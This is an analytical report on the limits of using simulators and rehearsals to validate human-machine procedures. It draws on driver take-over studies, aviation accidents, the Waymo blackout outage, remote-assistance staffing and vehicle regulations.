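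Sometimes even the ranking changes. *Feel the Presence* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people keep secrets for robot and human tour guides. When researchers repeated it in virtual reality, people were more willing to keep a secret for the less social robot, which contradicted the original result. Keeping a secret is very different from handing over a bracket, but the example shows that designers can't assume relative validity.

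### Taking back control on a real motorway

Nearly all take-over experiments use only simulators, so those that also test drivers on real roads are valuable. In *Transition to Manual* (2017), Eriksson, Banks and Stanton had 26 people drive a stationary simulator and 12 others drive a Tesla Model S on public motorways near Warwick. Every 30 to 45 seconds, drivers received a spoken and visual request to hand control to the automation or take it back. None of the requests was urgent, and the researchers told drivers to comply only when they felt it was safe.

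| Median time | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| To hand control to the automation | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |
| To take control back | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |

Drivers took back control about 1.5 seconds faster on the road than in the simulator, so the simulator lacked absolute validity. Eriksson and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the driving environment, including the greater risk people perceive on a real road. They cite two earlier studies in which drivers also used in-car controls faster on the road.

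Other differences between the groups make it hard to say how much of the gap comes from the simulator. Drivers in the simulator had to find a button on a touchscreen, while those in the Tesla could use a stalk beside the wheel, press the brake or steer. The Tesla drivers had also completed extended training for insurance reasons and had experience with driver assistance, which the simulator drivers lacked. These advantages would probably have made them faster in any setting.

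The researchers claim strong relative validity, based on correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 between simulator and road times. Different people drove in each setting, so the researchers matched drivers by age, sex and experience, then sorted each setting's times from fastest to slowest before correlating them. Sorting both lists inflates the correlation, so these figures are much less impressive than they look.

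Sorting almost guarantees a high correlation. Suppose three drivers take 3, 4 and 8 seconds in a simulator, and their matched partners take 6, 3 and 2 seconds on the road. The correlation is −0.82, because the slowest driver in the simulator has the fastest partner. After sorting, the road times become 2, 3 and 6, and the correlation is more than 0.99. The high figure does show that the two sets of times have a similar shape, with many quick responses and a few very slow ones.

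The order of the two kinds of transition is a better test of relative validity, and it differed between the simulator and the road. In the simulator, taking control back was 0.36 seconds slower than the other transition, while on the road it was 0.10 seconds faster. These results are no evidence that the simulator preserves the order, but they are only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the differences are small and the controls were not the same.

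Both groups also expected a request at any moment, because they received about one every 40 seconds, whereas a commuter may go weeks without one. This expectation probably shortened response times both in the simulator and on the road, so the comparison does not measure how large that effect is.

### How the comparisons add up

| Comparison | Absolute validity | Relative validity |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from Pepper (Ogi and colleagues; Li) | No: people kept farther from the virtual robot | Not shown |
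| Reaction to a lunging arm (Oyekan and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Guarding servers (Dallas and colleagues) | Not shown: similar scores, but a wide margin of error | Not tested |
| Building with a robot arm (Hümmer and colleagues) | Not shown | Partly: same favourite strategy in one of two tasks |
| Taking back control of a car (Eriksson and colleagues) | No: slower in the simulator | Claimed, but the method cannot show it |

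Part of this record's weakness comes from the experiments rather than the simulators. Testing two handover signals with the same workers, both in a headset and in a factory, would help a designer more than another comparison of average scores.

### A correct ranking that still leaves too little time

Designers can make a dangerous decision even when a simulator has good relative validity. In an invented example, a robot arm is about to swing across a workbench, and the worker needs a warning to step clear. The designers test a lamp and a buzzer in virtual reality and look at the slowest 5% of responses.

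| Warning | Time to step clear, simulator | Time to step clear, factory |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 2.1 s | 3.0 s |
| Buzzer | 1.5 s | 2.3 s |

The simulator correctly shows that the buzzer is better. The designers choose it, add a 20% margin to the simulated time and let the arm move 1.8 seconds after the warning. In the factory, a slow worker is still in the way half a second after the arm starts. If the arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, it has travelled 25 centimetres by then.

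The volunteers in this example were faster because they were waiting for the warning. In Eriksson and colleagues' experiment, the simulator times were too long. Because the error can go in either direction, a designer cannot correct simulated times with a standard factor, and needs measurements from the real workplace or a margin that allows for both kinds of error.

### Learning a response that is wrong in reality

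A person can also carry a habit from the simulator into the real workplace. Psychologists call this negative transfer when the earlier learning makes later performance worse. It begins when the simulator responds wrongly to an action, so that a poor response seems to work or a good one seems to fail. The person adjusts and practises the adjustment. Later, a similar situation at work triggers the practised response, but the real machine reacts differently.

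Suppose a volunteer's virtual hand can pass through the robot's arm during the bracket handover. Reaching in early saves time and carries no risk in the simulator, so the volunteer learns to do it. If that person later works at the real station, the rehearsal has made an injury more likely. The designers may also write the habit into the procedure, because the quickest participants all reached in early.

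The best-known case is the crash of American Airlines Flight 587 on 12 November 2001. The Airbus A300-600 took off from New York and flew into the wake turbulence of a Boeing 747. The first officer moved the rudder fully from side to side several times, and the resulting forces tore off the tail fin. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died.

In its 2004 report on the accident, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the first officer's rudder movements were unnecessary and excessive. It found that the design of the aircraft's rudder system and parts of the airline's training for recovering from unusual positions had contributed to the accident.

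One simulator exercise in that programme began with wake turbulence. To make the aircraft roll steeply, the simulator temporarily weakened the effect of the pilot's controls. A pilot who responded normally would see the aircraft keep rolling, and might learn that wake turbulence is extremely dangerous and calls for large control movements. In a real A300-600 at that speed, a small pedal movement produced all the available rudder.

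The NTSB found that the exercise could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of wake turbulence and taught him to use the controls in ways that would have surprising effects in flight. Investigators could not ask him, but a captain who had flown with him years earlier told them that he had used the rudder aggressively after a wake encounter and had cited the training programme as his reason. This supports the link, but the investigators also found that he tended to overreact to wake turbulence, and the training may only have strengthened that tendency.

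### The Boeing 737 MAX simulators

The second case draws on well-documented official findings and a press report that people often confuse with them. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots can switch off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and move it by turning a wheel by hand, but at high speed the air can press on the tail so hard that the wheel is very difficult to turn.

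The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report on the second crash records that the crew switched off the motor and that the first officer said the manual trim was not working. In safety recommendations issued in September 2019, the NTSB examined how Boeing had used simulators to assess MCAS. Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause it, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms that the failure would set off. In the accidents, the crews faced several alarms at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

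In May 2019, after both 737 MAX crashes, the *New York Times* reported that simulators for the plane did not reproduce the great force pilots would need to turn the trim wheel at high speed. Boeing said it had corrected the simulator software, which confirms the fault but does not show how it affected anyone's training. The report did not establish that the fault had contributed to either crash.

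Harmful transfer is still a clear risk. A crew that had practised with a wheel that turned easily could count on it in an emergency and lose time before trying something else. The official finding about missing alarms shows a second problem, which is that the test pilots responded to a simpler emergency than the one that later occurred. This problem is probably the more common one in rehearsals of joint procedures. A team that simulates only the arm stopping will not learn how a worker copes when two lamps also flash and the supervisor's phone rings.

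### Does more realism help?

One remedy is to make simulators more realistic, and some of the complaints described above support this. Oyekan and colleagues' participants complained about the lack of sound and vibration. *Feel the Presence* points out that virtual-reality experiments with robots usually rely on controllers or hand tracking, even when they involve physical contact, so people cannot feel the robot.

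But added realism does not always change behaviour. Li varied how familiar the virtual surroundings looked and whether the sound came from the right direction. The results were consistent across versions but still differed from those with the real robot. People trusted the museum robot about as much on an ordinary screen as in a headset.

Research on medical training has led some educators to reject realism as a general goal. Norman, Dore and Grierson found in a 2012 review, *The Minimal Relationship Between Simulation Fidelity and Transfer of Learning*, that elaborate simulators had little or no advantage over simple ones in most of the experiments they examined. In *Reconsidering Fidelity in Simulation-Based Training* (2014), Hamstra and colleagues argued that educators should worry less about whether a simulator looks like a patient and more about whether it works like one for the task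 they are teaching.

The aviation cases fit this view. Airline simulators have realistic cockpits, and a better picture outside the window would not have corrected the weakened controls in the Flight 587 exercise or the missing alarms in Boeing's tests. But a functional match can also require physical realism, as with the trim wheel, where the force on the wheel determines whether the pilot can carry out the step.

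However, the medical research measured how well people learned, while a designer who rehearses a procedure often wants to know how long people take or how close they stand. A simple simulator that teaches a skill well may still produce inaccurate times or distances. The research is therefore a good reason not to pay for realism indiscriminately, but it doesn't show that a simple simulator is good enough to set a safety limit.

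Designers can go through the procedure and ask what the person needs to see, hear or feel at each step. For the bracket handover, the lamp needs the right colours, brightness and delay. The release needs weight, so a real two-kilogram bracket on a stand, tracked by the headset, would matter more than a perfect picture of the factory walls. Fear of injury is harder to reproduce, but the designers can at least time future workers doing the harmless steps, such as noticing the lamp and reaching for the bracket, at the real station with the arm locked in place. If those times differ from the ones in the headset, the simulated times for the dangerous steps are suspect too.

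## Failures that are too rare, slow or widespread for a rehearsal to show

A rehearsal can miss failures even if the headset times match those at the real station and the virtual arm behaves exactly like the real one. It can miss a failure that happens once in a thousand handovers, one that develops over months as the worker gets used to the robot, or one that occurs only when hundreds of machines need help at the same moment.

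### What 60 clean runs show

The designers run the bracket handover 60 times and nobody drops anything. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability is only 5%, so it solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, the bound is about 3/*n*.

After sixty runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%. On a line with 500 handovers a day, that could mean up to 25 dropped brackets.

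An event that occurs in 1% of runs has a 0.99ⁿ chance of never appearing in n runs, and this chance falls below 5% at 299 runs. Volunteers who complete 40 handovers in an afternoon would need eight afternoons to do that many. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, or 750 afternoons. At a rate of one in 10,000, the line would still drop a bracket every 20 working days on average.

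Kalra and Paddock estimate that automated vehicles may have to drive up to hundreds of billions of miles before anyone can confidently call them as reliable as human drivers (cited in Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019, *Beyond Safety Drivers*).

Simulated workers can complete 30,000 handovers cheaply, but the bound then applies only to simulated workers.

### Why repeated runs count for less

The formula applies only if the runs are independent. If some people always rest a hand on the bracket and wait, while others always pull, twenty runs by one person provide no more information than the first. The table shows the upper bound for 60 clean runs under both assumptions.

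| Who does the 60 runs | If every run is independent | If the result depends only on the person |
|---|---|---|
| 3 people, 20 runs each | 5% | 63% |
| 12 people, 5 runs each | 5% | 22% |
| 60 people, 1 run each | 5% | 5% |

The right figure is usually between those in the last two columns. Testing 60 people once each gives the strongest bound, but it doesn't show how anyone behaves on their twentieth handover.

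Runs that share a scenario have the same weakness. If the lamp has the same brightness in all 60 runs, they provide little evidence about how the procedure would work on a sunny morning, however many people take part. Changing the procedure also restarts the count of clean runs, because the earlier ones tested a different procedure.

### Staging the rare event

Designers can avoid most of the waiting by causing the event on purpose. Suppose the wrist sensor wrongly registers a pull once in 1,000 handovers. The designers inject this fault into one run for each of 60 workers, and every worker keeps hold of the bracket. The upper bound on the chance of a drop after a false pull is then 5%, so this fault should cause a drop in at most one handover in 20,000. Establishing the same bound without injection would take about 60,000 runs without a drop.

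However, the one-in-1,000 figure has to come from another source, such as maintenance records, and any error in it carries over to the result. Fault injection also covers only faults that somebody has thought of, although a guided search can suggest more.

A rehearsal also cannot reproduce the rarity of the event, which affects how people perform. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching cluttered images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A volunteer who meets a false pull every few minutes will probably be too alert, like the drivers who expected a take-over request. Staging the fault once, late in a long and uneventful session, would be closer to factory conditions, but each session would yield only one observation.

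### Weeks without a fault

People start paying less attention to reliable automation within a single session. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people monitor an automated system while doing other tasks. After about 20 minutes, those whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. An ordinary rehearsal can show this effect if the designers let the system run undisturbed for that long.

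Other changes take weeks to appear. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues lent cars to 20 drivers for four weeks. Ten of them had a Volvo that could keep its lane and its distance from the car ahead. At first, these drivers seemed about as engaged with the system on as with it off, so a one-day test would have found almost no difference. By the end, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel, with the system on than with it off.

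Drivers also learn to work around safeguards. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2024 on 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. They quickly learned the timing of its attention reminders and responded just in time to prevent stronger warnings.

Hospitals provide a clearer example of informal shortcuts. Many nurses have to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband before giving a drug, so that a computer can check for a mismatch. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel et al., 2008) identified 15 kinds of workaround, including sticking spare copies of patients' barcodes to carts and doorframes, and traced them to 31 causes, such as barcodes that would not scan. The study recorded shortcuts already in use, so it cannot show how quickly they spread. It suggests, though, that a rehearsal with clean wristbands and new scanners would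 give nurses little reason to invent them.

A few simulator experiments have followed people for longer than a day:

- Five days: Burnett, Large and Salanitri (2019), in *How Will Drivers Interact with Vehicles of the Future?*, had about 50 drivers make the same half-hour journey in an automated car on five consecutive days. Their trust grew during the week. They steered unsteadily just after taking back control, though they improved with practice.
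- Six weeks: Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The Evolution of Mental Model, Trust and Acceptance of Adaptive Cruise Control*, had 51 people drive a 56-kilometre route three times. People who had received a correct description of the system trusted it more each time. Problems they had read about but never met tended to drop out of their understanding of the system.

The six-week result is worrying for any procedure that relies on a printed warning. A worker may know on the first day that the gripper can open by itself, but no longer think about it after a month and 10,000 smooth handovers. Even this experiment gave each driver only 168 kilometres of practice, a distance many commuters drive in a week.

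Designers can extend a rehearsal by inviting the same people back, or by recruiting workers who have already used the machine for a month. They can also record the shortcuts that workers take at the first installed station and have the simulated worker use them. A shortcut that nearly everyone takes may mean that a step is too slow or awkward.

### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and driverless Waymo taxis came to a halt at junctions across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes the joint human-machine procedure for a traffic light without power. The car treats the junction as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. Sometimes it also sends a request to a remote worker, who confirms that it is safe to go.

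In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says that a car waits until a remote worker has dealt with its request, and that this usually happens promptly. The filing mentions no time limit after which the car does something else.

The table combines the filing with text messages between the mayor and Waymo's co-chief executive, which appear in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

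| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | Traffic lights start to fail. The cars cross dark junctions without notable trouble. |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers take longer. |
| 17:46 | The mayor writes that a Waymo car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. |
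| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service. |
| 20:24 | Waymo's co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear. |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which the car could not, by the regulator's definition, proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the car after the others.

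That leaves at most 63 retrievals. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives the same number for cars reported stopped in intersections, so the two figures may describe the same cars. Waymo's count includes retrievals of cars parked out of traffic, so it is unclear how many cars blocked an intersection.

Waymo's hotline for first responders also failed. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. Such training can teach a firefighter whom to call about one stalled car, but the hotline also has to handle many calls about different cars at once.

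Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News says the cars lost contact with their base when the 5G mobile network failed. In its filing, Waymo blames the surge in requests and doesn't mention a network failure. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars themselves. The filing supports his view, since the cars had coped with the dark traffic lights for about five hours before the requests piled up.

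Waymo also says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day. One car tested at one dark junction would very probably have passed. If Waymo had tested 7,000 such crossings on quiet days without a failure, the 3/*n* rule would have put the failure rate below one in 2,300. That bound would not have applied during the power cut, because the cars were competing for the same remote workers and the crossings were therefore no longer independent.

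According to Waymo, it introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, and they worked during smaller outages. The fleet then outgrew the procedure.

### A queue of 1,000 vehicles

An invented fleet shows how abruptly this can happen. It has 1,000 vehicles, and a helper needs 30 seconds to answer a request.

| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Each vehicle sends a request | Every 2 hours | Every 5 minutes |
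| Requests per hour | 500 | 12,000 |
| Helpers occupied on average | About 4 | 100 |
| Share of time one helper is busy with one vehicle | 0.4% | 10% |

The last row describes a rehearsal with one vehicle and one helper. In both conditions, the helper is idle at least 90% of the time and answers every request immediately. Nothing in the recording would suggest that the fleet needs four helpers on one day and 100 on another.

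Requests arrive unevenly, so the company needs a few more than four helpers on an ordinary day. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, uses a formula from call centres, Erlang C, for such estimates. If *A* is the average number of busy helpers and *N* the number on duty, the probability that a request has to wait is:

P = X ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)! + X), where X = (Aᴺ ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A)

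For the invented fleet, eight helpers would leave about 7% of requests waiting, usually for a few seconds. That looks like generous staffing.

During the power cut, 200 requests arrive in the first minute, but the eight helpers can answer only 16 a minute. A waiting vehicle sends no further requests, so the queue stops growing once only 80 vehicles are still moving. The other 920 are stopped, and each waits nearly an hour for an answer. About 800 are already stopped after ten minutes, so a company that takes an hour to react will be far too late to prevent the backlog.

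Waymo has not published how often its cars sent requests that evening. If each car sent one every five minutes, an invented rate, 829 cars on the road at once would keep 83 helpers busy. In a statement on remote assistance, Waymo (2026) says it had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000.

Goodall described this kind of shortage 17 months before the power cut. He had earlier estimated that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if each vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment, and if they all needed help at once, the whole country's operators would be too few.

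Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently, but during a power cut they do not. Daw and colleagues developed staffing methods for requests that arrive in large batches. In their main example, a computer responds to one vehicle's request by simulating several things that might happen next and sending each to a different person, which creates a batch. They conclude that remote support is still much more efficient than a safety driver in every car. This may well be true on most days, but with a driver in every car, no car has to wait for one during a power cut.

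### What changed after the power cut

Waymo says it now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. In the invented fleet, cutting requests from one every five minutes to one an hour would reduce busy helpers from 100 to about eight. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager admitted that the company had not performed well and promised a line of communication that stays open during large events.

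Outside experts wanted more than a fix to this one procedure. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that the company can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations after a catastrophic failure. Waymo told the state commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues to address in the current rulemaking.

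California's motor vehicle department has since tightened its rules. Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The power cut did not prompt these provisions, which implement a law that predates it.

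Three days later, Waymo cars added to the gridlock after San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) relays a local newspaper's report that other Waymo cars lined up behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. Human drivers took a while to realise that the line was not moving. Waymo blamed extreme congestion. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for automated vehicles during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

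If the report is right, the cars in that line were stuck behind one another, and an alert for dark traffic signals would not have helped.

### Simulating the whole fleet

Engineers can study such failures with a discrete-event simulation, which jumps from one event to the next instead of calculating every movement. The simulation represents each vehicle mainly by its location and whether it is driving, waiting or receiving help. Because it leaves out details such as camera images and tyre friction, an ordinary computer can simulate thousands of vehicles over a whole day.

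*An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) uses this approach to plan staffing for trucks that people drive remotely. One remote driver for every two trucks was enough to keep the average wait below 20 minutes, and starting the shift at 8:00 instead of midnight or 5:00 allowed even fewer drivers. A robotaxi company would also need to look at the longest waits and where they happen, because a taxi in the middle of a junction can't wait 20 minutes the way a truck between trips may be able to.

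The company would rehearse a power cut by switching off the signals in a third of the simulated city at once and counting the stationary cars every minute. The model should let a stopped car block the cars behind it, since they may then send their own requests. It should also include the emergency hotline and the crews who retrieve stranded cars. A post by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, calls for emergency planning that covers lost communications and overwhelmed assistants and retrieval crews.

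The company could then compare remedies such as more helpers, a regional blackout setting, or a rule that a car pulls over if nobody answers within a minute, all before the next emergency. It could also test how remedies interact. Cars leaving a blacked-out area must cross dark junctions, so an order to clear the area might set off another surge of requests.

Smaller rehearsals can supply some of the few numbers that the result depends on. A detailed simulation of one car can estimate how often it needs confirmation at a dark junction. The 30-second response time is harder to estimate, because a helper with 200 requests on the screen may work faster, make more mistakes or give up on difficult cases. The company could measure this by having its remote staff work a full shift with a simulated fleet, without telling them when the lights will go out.

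## From a passed rehearsal to a decision to deploy

Suppose the designers of the bracket handover have repaired the circular wait. The printed card now tells the worker to pull as soon as the light turns amber. If no pull comes, the gripper stays shut and the arm takes the bracket back to the tray. The new procedure then passes a simulated search and a round of sessions with volunteers. The factory's managers still have to decide whether to install the robot, and the pass supports that decision only if four premises hold:

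1. The simulation is accurate wherever the procedure depends on it.
2. The people in the rehearsal behaved as the staff will.
3. The test cases cover the serious hazards.
4. The system that goes into the factory is the one that passed.

These four premises support deployment within the limits the tests covered. A designer who is 90% sure of each premise, and whose doubts are independent, should be only about 66% sure that all four hold (0.9⁴). A procedure can be safe even if the rehearsal fails to show it, so the other 34% is not the chance of an accident.

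### Evidence for and against each premise

| Premise | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate simulation | The real arm's delays, stopping distance and grip match the simulated values | The real controller reacts 0.15 seconds later than the simulated one |
| Realistic behaviour | Future staff took part after the normal briefing, and their times on harmless steps match those at the real station | Only engineers or simulated partners took part, or workers later adopt a shortcut that nobody rehearsed |
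| Serious hazards covered | Every serious outcome in the hazard analysis has test cases, and the search found flaws that the designers had planted | The search counted collisions but not falling brackets |
| Same system | Software, equipment, layout and staffing match the record of the rehearsal | An update changes the moment at which the arm stops |

The first premise does not require the simulation to be accurate about everything. Designers can use a sensitivity analysis, changing the simulated values to see which ones affect the result. If a longer sensor delay might turn a pass into a failure but a different floor colour has no effect, the delay is worth measuring carefully. Changing one value at a time can miss the effects of combinations, such as a heavy bracket and a slippery gripper.

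The second premise can only be provisional, because a rehearsal before installation cannot include people who have used the real machine for months. The designers have to keep checking the premise after installation, for example by comparing how long workers wait at the amber light with the waiting times from the rehearsal.

No test can show that a list of hazards is complete. Designers can make a gap less likely by having someone outside the project write a second list and by collecting incident reports from similar stations.

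Managers can sometimes make up for a weak premise by narrowing the conclusion. If each volunteer worked with only one robot arm, managers can limit the deployment to one arm per worker. Narrowing doesn't help when the error affects every handover, as a wrong stopping time would.

Even if all four premises hold, the managers still have to compare the robot with what they do now. If workers currently hurt their backs lifting brackets from a pallet, waiting for more evidence also puts them at risk.

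### When the system changes after the rehearsal

The fourth premise, that the deployed system matches the one assessed, is the easiest to check but also the one that most easily stops being true. In March 2019, the *Seattle Times* reported that Boeing had told regulators in its safety analysis for the 737 MAX that MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down in both crashes, could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. On the delivered aircraft, MCAS could move it by 2.5 degrees each time it activated, so anyone who relied on the analysis was judging a much weaker system than the one in service.

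For a joint procedure, the system includes the people, the room and the printed card as well as the machine. The table lists suggestions for what to repeat after common changes to the bracket handover.

| Change | What it can invalidate | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the robot's policy | Any result that depends on the robot's movements or timing | All recorded scenarios and the search, plus sessions with staff if people could notice a difference |
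| New sensor, or an old one in a new position | Delays, blind spots and the safe distance | Measurements on the real machine, then the scenarios that depend on detecting people |
| New room layout | Walking routes, reach and lines of sight | The search with the new layout, then a walkthrough on site |
| One worker for two arms instead of one | Response times and the ability to deal with a fault | Sessions with staff at the new workload |
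| New wording on the card or a new signal | People's understanding of the machine | Sessions with people who have not seen the old version |
| New version of the simulator | The comparison between simulation and reality | Old scenarios in both versions, and checks against the real machine |

The rehearsal does not need to be repeated after a change if the designers can explain why the change cannot affect what people perceive, what the machine senses, when either of them acts, or who is available to help. For example, new paint on the back of a control cabinet would normally qualify.

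A new version of a learned policy needs a particularly thorough repeat of the rehearsal. A programmer who edits one rule can often tell which behaviour will change, but retraining a neural network can alter its actions in situations it used to handle well. If the old version passes 95 of 100 scenarios and the new one passes 97, the new version's three failures may still all be in scenarios that the old one passed. The designers should compare the two versions scenario by scenario and assess how serious each new failure is.

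Small changes can also add up. If ten updates each delay the gripper by 0.02 seconds, no single update looks important, but the worker waits 0.2 seconds longer than anyone did in the rehearsal. It is therefore safer to compare each new version with the last one people rehearsed with, as well as with the version just before it.

Staffing changes are easy to overlook because they may happen without any engineer knowing. Waymo's fleet similarly outgrew its confirmation procedure, although each car still worked as before. A rehearsal's result should also expire, perhaps after a year, because workers' habits change even when nobody alters the system.

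### Rerunning a recorded scenario

Rerunning old scenarios takes little work if the designers saved enough information to reproduce them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, requires manufacturers to store every version of the simulation tools that produced data for certification and to be able to trace the data back to the version used. Models that involve chance must allow an exact rerun, which in practice means saving the random numbers as well as the starting conditions.

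The designers should first rerun the old version of the robot. If it no longer gives the old result, something else has changed, and a comparison with the new version would be misleading.

The regulation also distinguishes between open-loop testing, in which the simulated surroundings follow a recording whatever the machine does, and closed-loop testing, in which they respond to the machine. An open-loop test works well for checking whether a new camera program would have detected a worker's hand, because detecting the hand does not change its position.

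An open-loop test can give misleading results about timing. In one recording, the light turns amber at 4.0 seconds and the worker touches the bracket at 5.2 seconds. With the new policy, the light turns amber at 4.6 seconds, but the recorded worker still touches the bracket at 5.2, so the response seems to take 0.6 seconds instead of 1.2. If the light turned amber at 5.5 seconds, the worker would seem to have reached too early, although a real person would probably have waited.

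The designers could delay the recorded touch by the same amount as the light, but this assumes the worker was responding to the light, not to the arm slowing down. A recording is reliable only until the new version does something the worker would have noticed. From then on, the rerun needs a simulated partner or a real person.

### How vehicle rules judge a simulation

The EU regulation requires a credibility assessment, which examines whether a simulation is good enough for a particular use. The manufacturer must document its assumptions, its data, the competence of the people who run the simulation, and how the results compare with physical tests. It must also identify the values that affect the results most, estimate the remaining uncertainty, and add safety margins where necessary. The approval authority assesses this documentation and may run its own physical tests.

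No universal threshold defines how closely a simulation must match reality, so the manufacturer has to justify why the difference is acceptable for the purpose of the test. This is sensible because choosing between two warning signals needs less accuracy than setting a safety distance. But the manufacturer then both proposes the threshold and shows that it has met it, so much depends on how critically the authority examines the justification.

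The manufacturer must choose enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulation performs the same way in other scenarios. No finite set of comparisons can guarantee this, because a small change in a scene can make a robot's success rate fall sharply.

The credibility assessment mainly addresses the first premise, and its rules on versions help with the fourth. It helps less with human behaviour. The regulation describes driving simulators as a way to test how people and automation interact, but its examples of what to validate are models of the vehicle, the sensors and the surroundings, including other road users. A manufacturer could show that simulated braking is accurate without learning whether people in the simulator behave as they would in the car.

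The regulation also removes the need to rehearse one difficult joint procedure, in which a person has to take the wheel of a moving vehicle within seven seconds. A vehicle that a person can also drive may switch between manual and automated driving only while it is stationary.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated valet parking in March 2026. Its tests include leaving the car at a designated place to park itself, getting it back, and overriding it from inside and outside. An engineer who knows the system could carry out every step of these joint procedures, so the tests can show that the controls work, but not that a driver in a hurry understands them. The new rules are stronger on the fourth premise because the operating manual must define everyone's role and include a process for assessing planned changes to the operating conditions.

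The UN's new rules on automated driving cover drivers taking control of a moving car. The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the new regulation as number 185. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), published before the vote, explains that the rules include cars that drive themselves in some situations and require the driver to resume control in others. Manufacturers must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

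UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the rules rely more on this safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in use than on fixed tests with pass marks. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a parallel text that countries outside the UN's approval system can choose to adopt, requires a combination of virtual, track and real-world testing. The draft also covered the safety of interactions between users and the system, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

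It is still unclear how much evidence about drivers authorities will demand. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that under the draft, unsatisfied authorities could require demonstrations, audits or more tests. The detailed guidance is unfinished and could be adopted in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposed explanation of the rules, would let authorities do some of their own confirmatory tests virtually, but those tests should stay within what the simulation tools can do.

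After EU approval, manufacturers must also report serious collisions without delay and submit a yearly report on other events, including user errors and misuse. The yearly report must show that the vehicles perform consistently with the assessment made before they went on sale. The authority can use these reports to discover whether one of the premises was wrong.

### Real crews in a simulated control room

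The nuclear industry tests joint procedures much more directly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses NUREG-0711, last revised in 2012, to review how nuclear plant designers have accounted for human performance. The review includes integrated system validation, in which crews of plant operators work through normal operation and emergencies in a simulated control room. The plants use conventional automation rather than an embodied AI agent, but the method applies to both.

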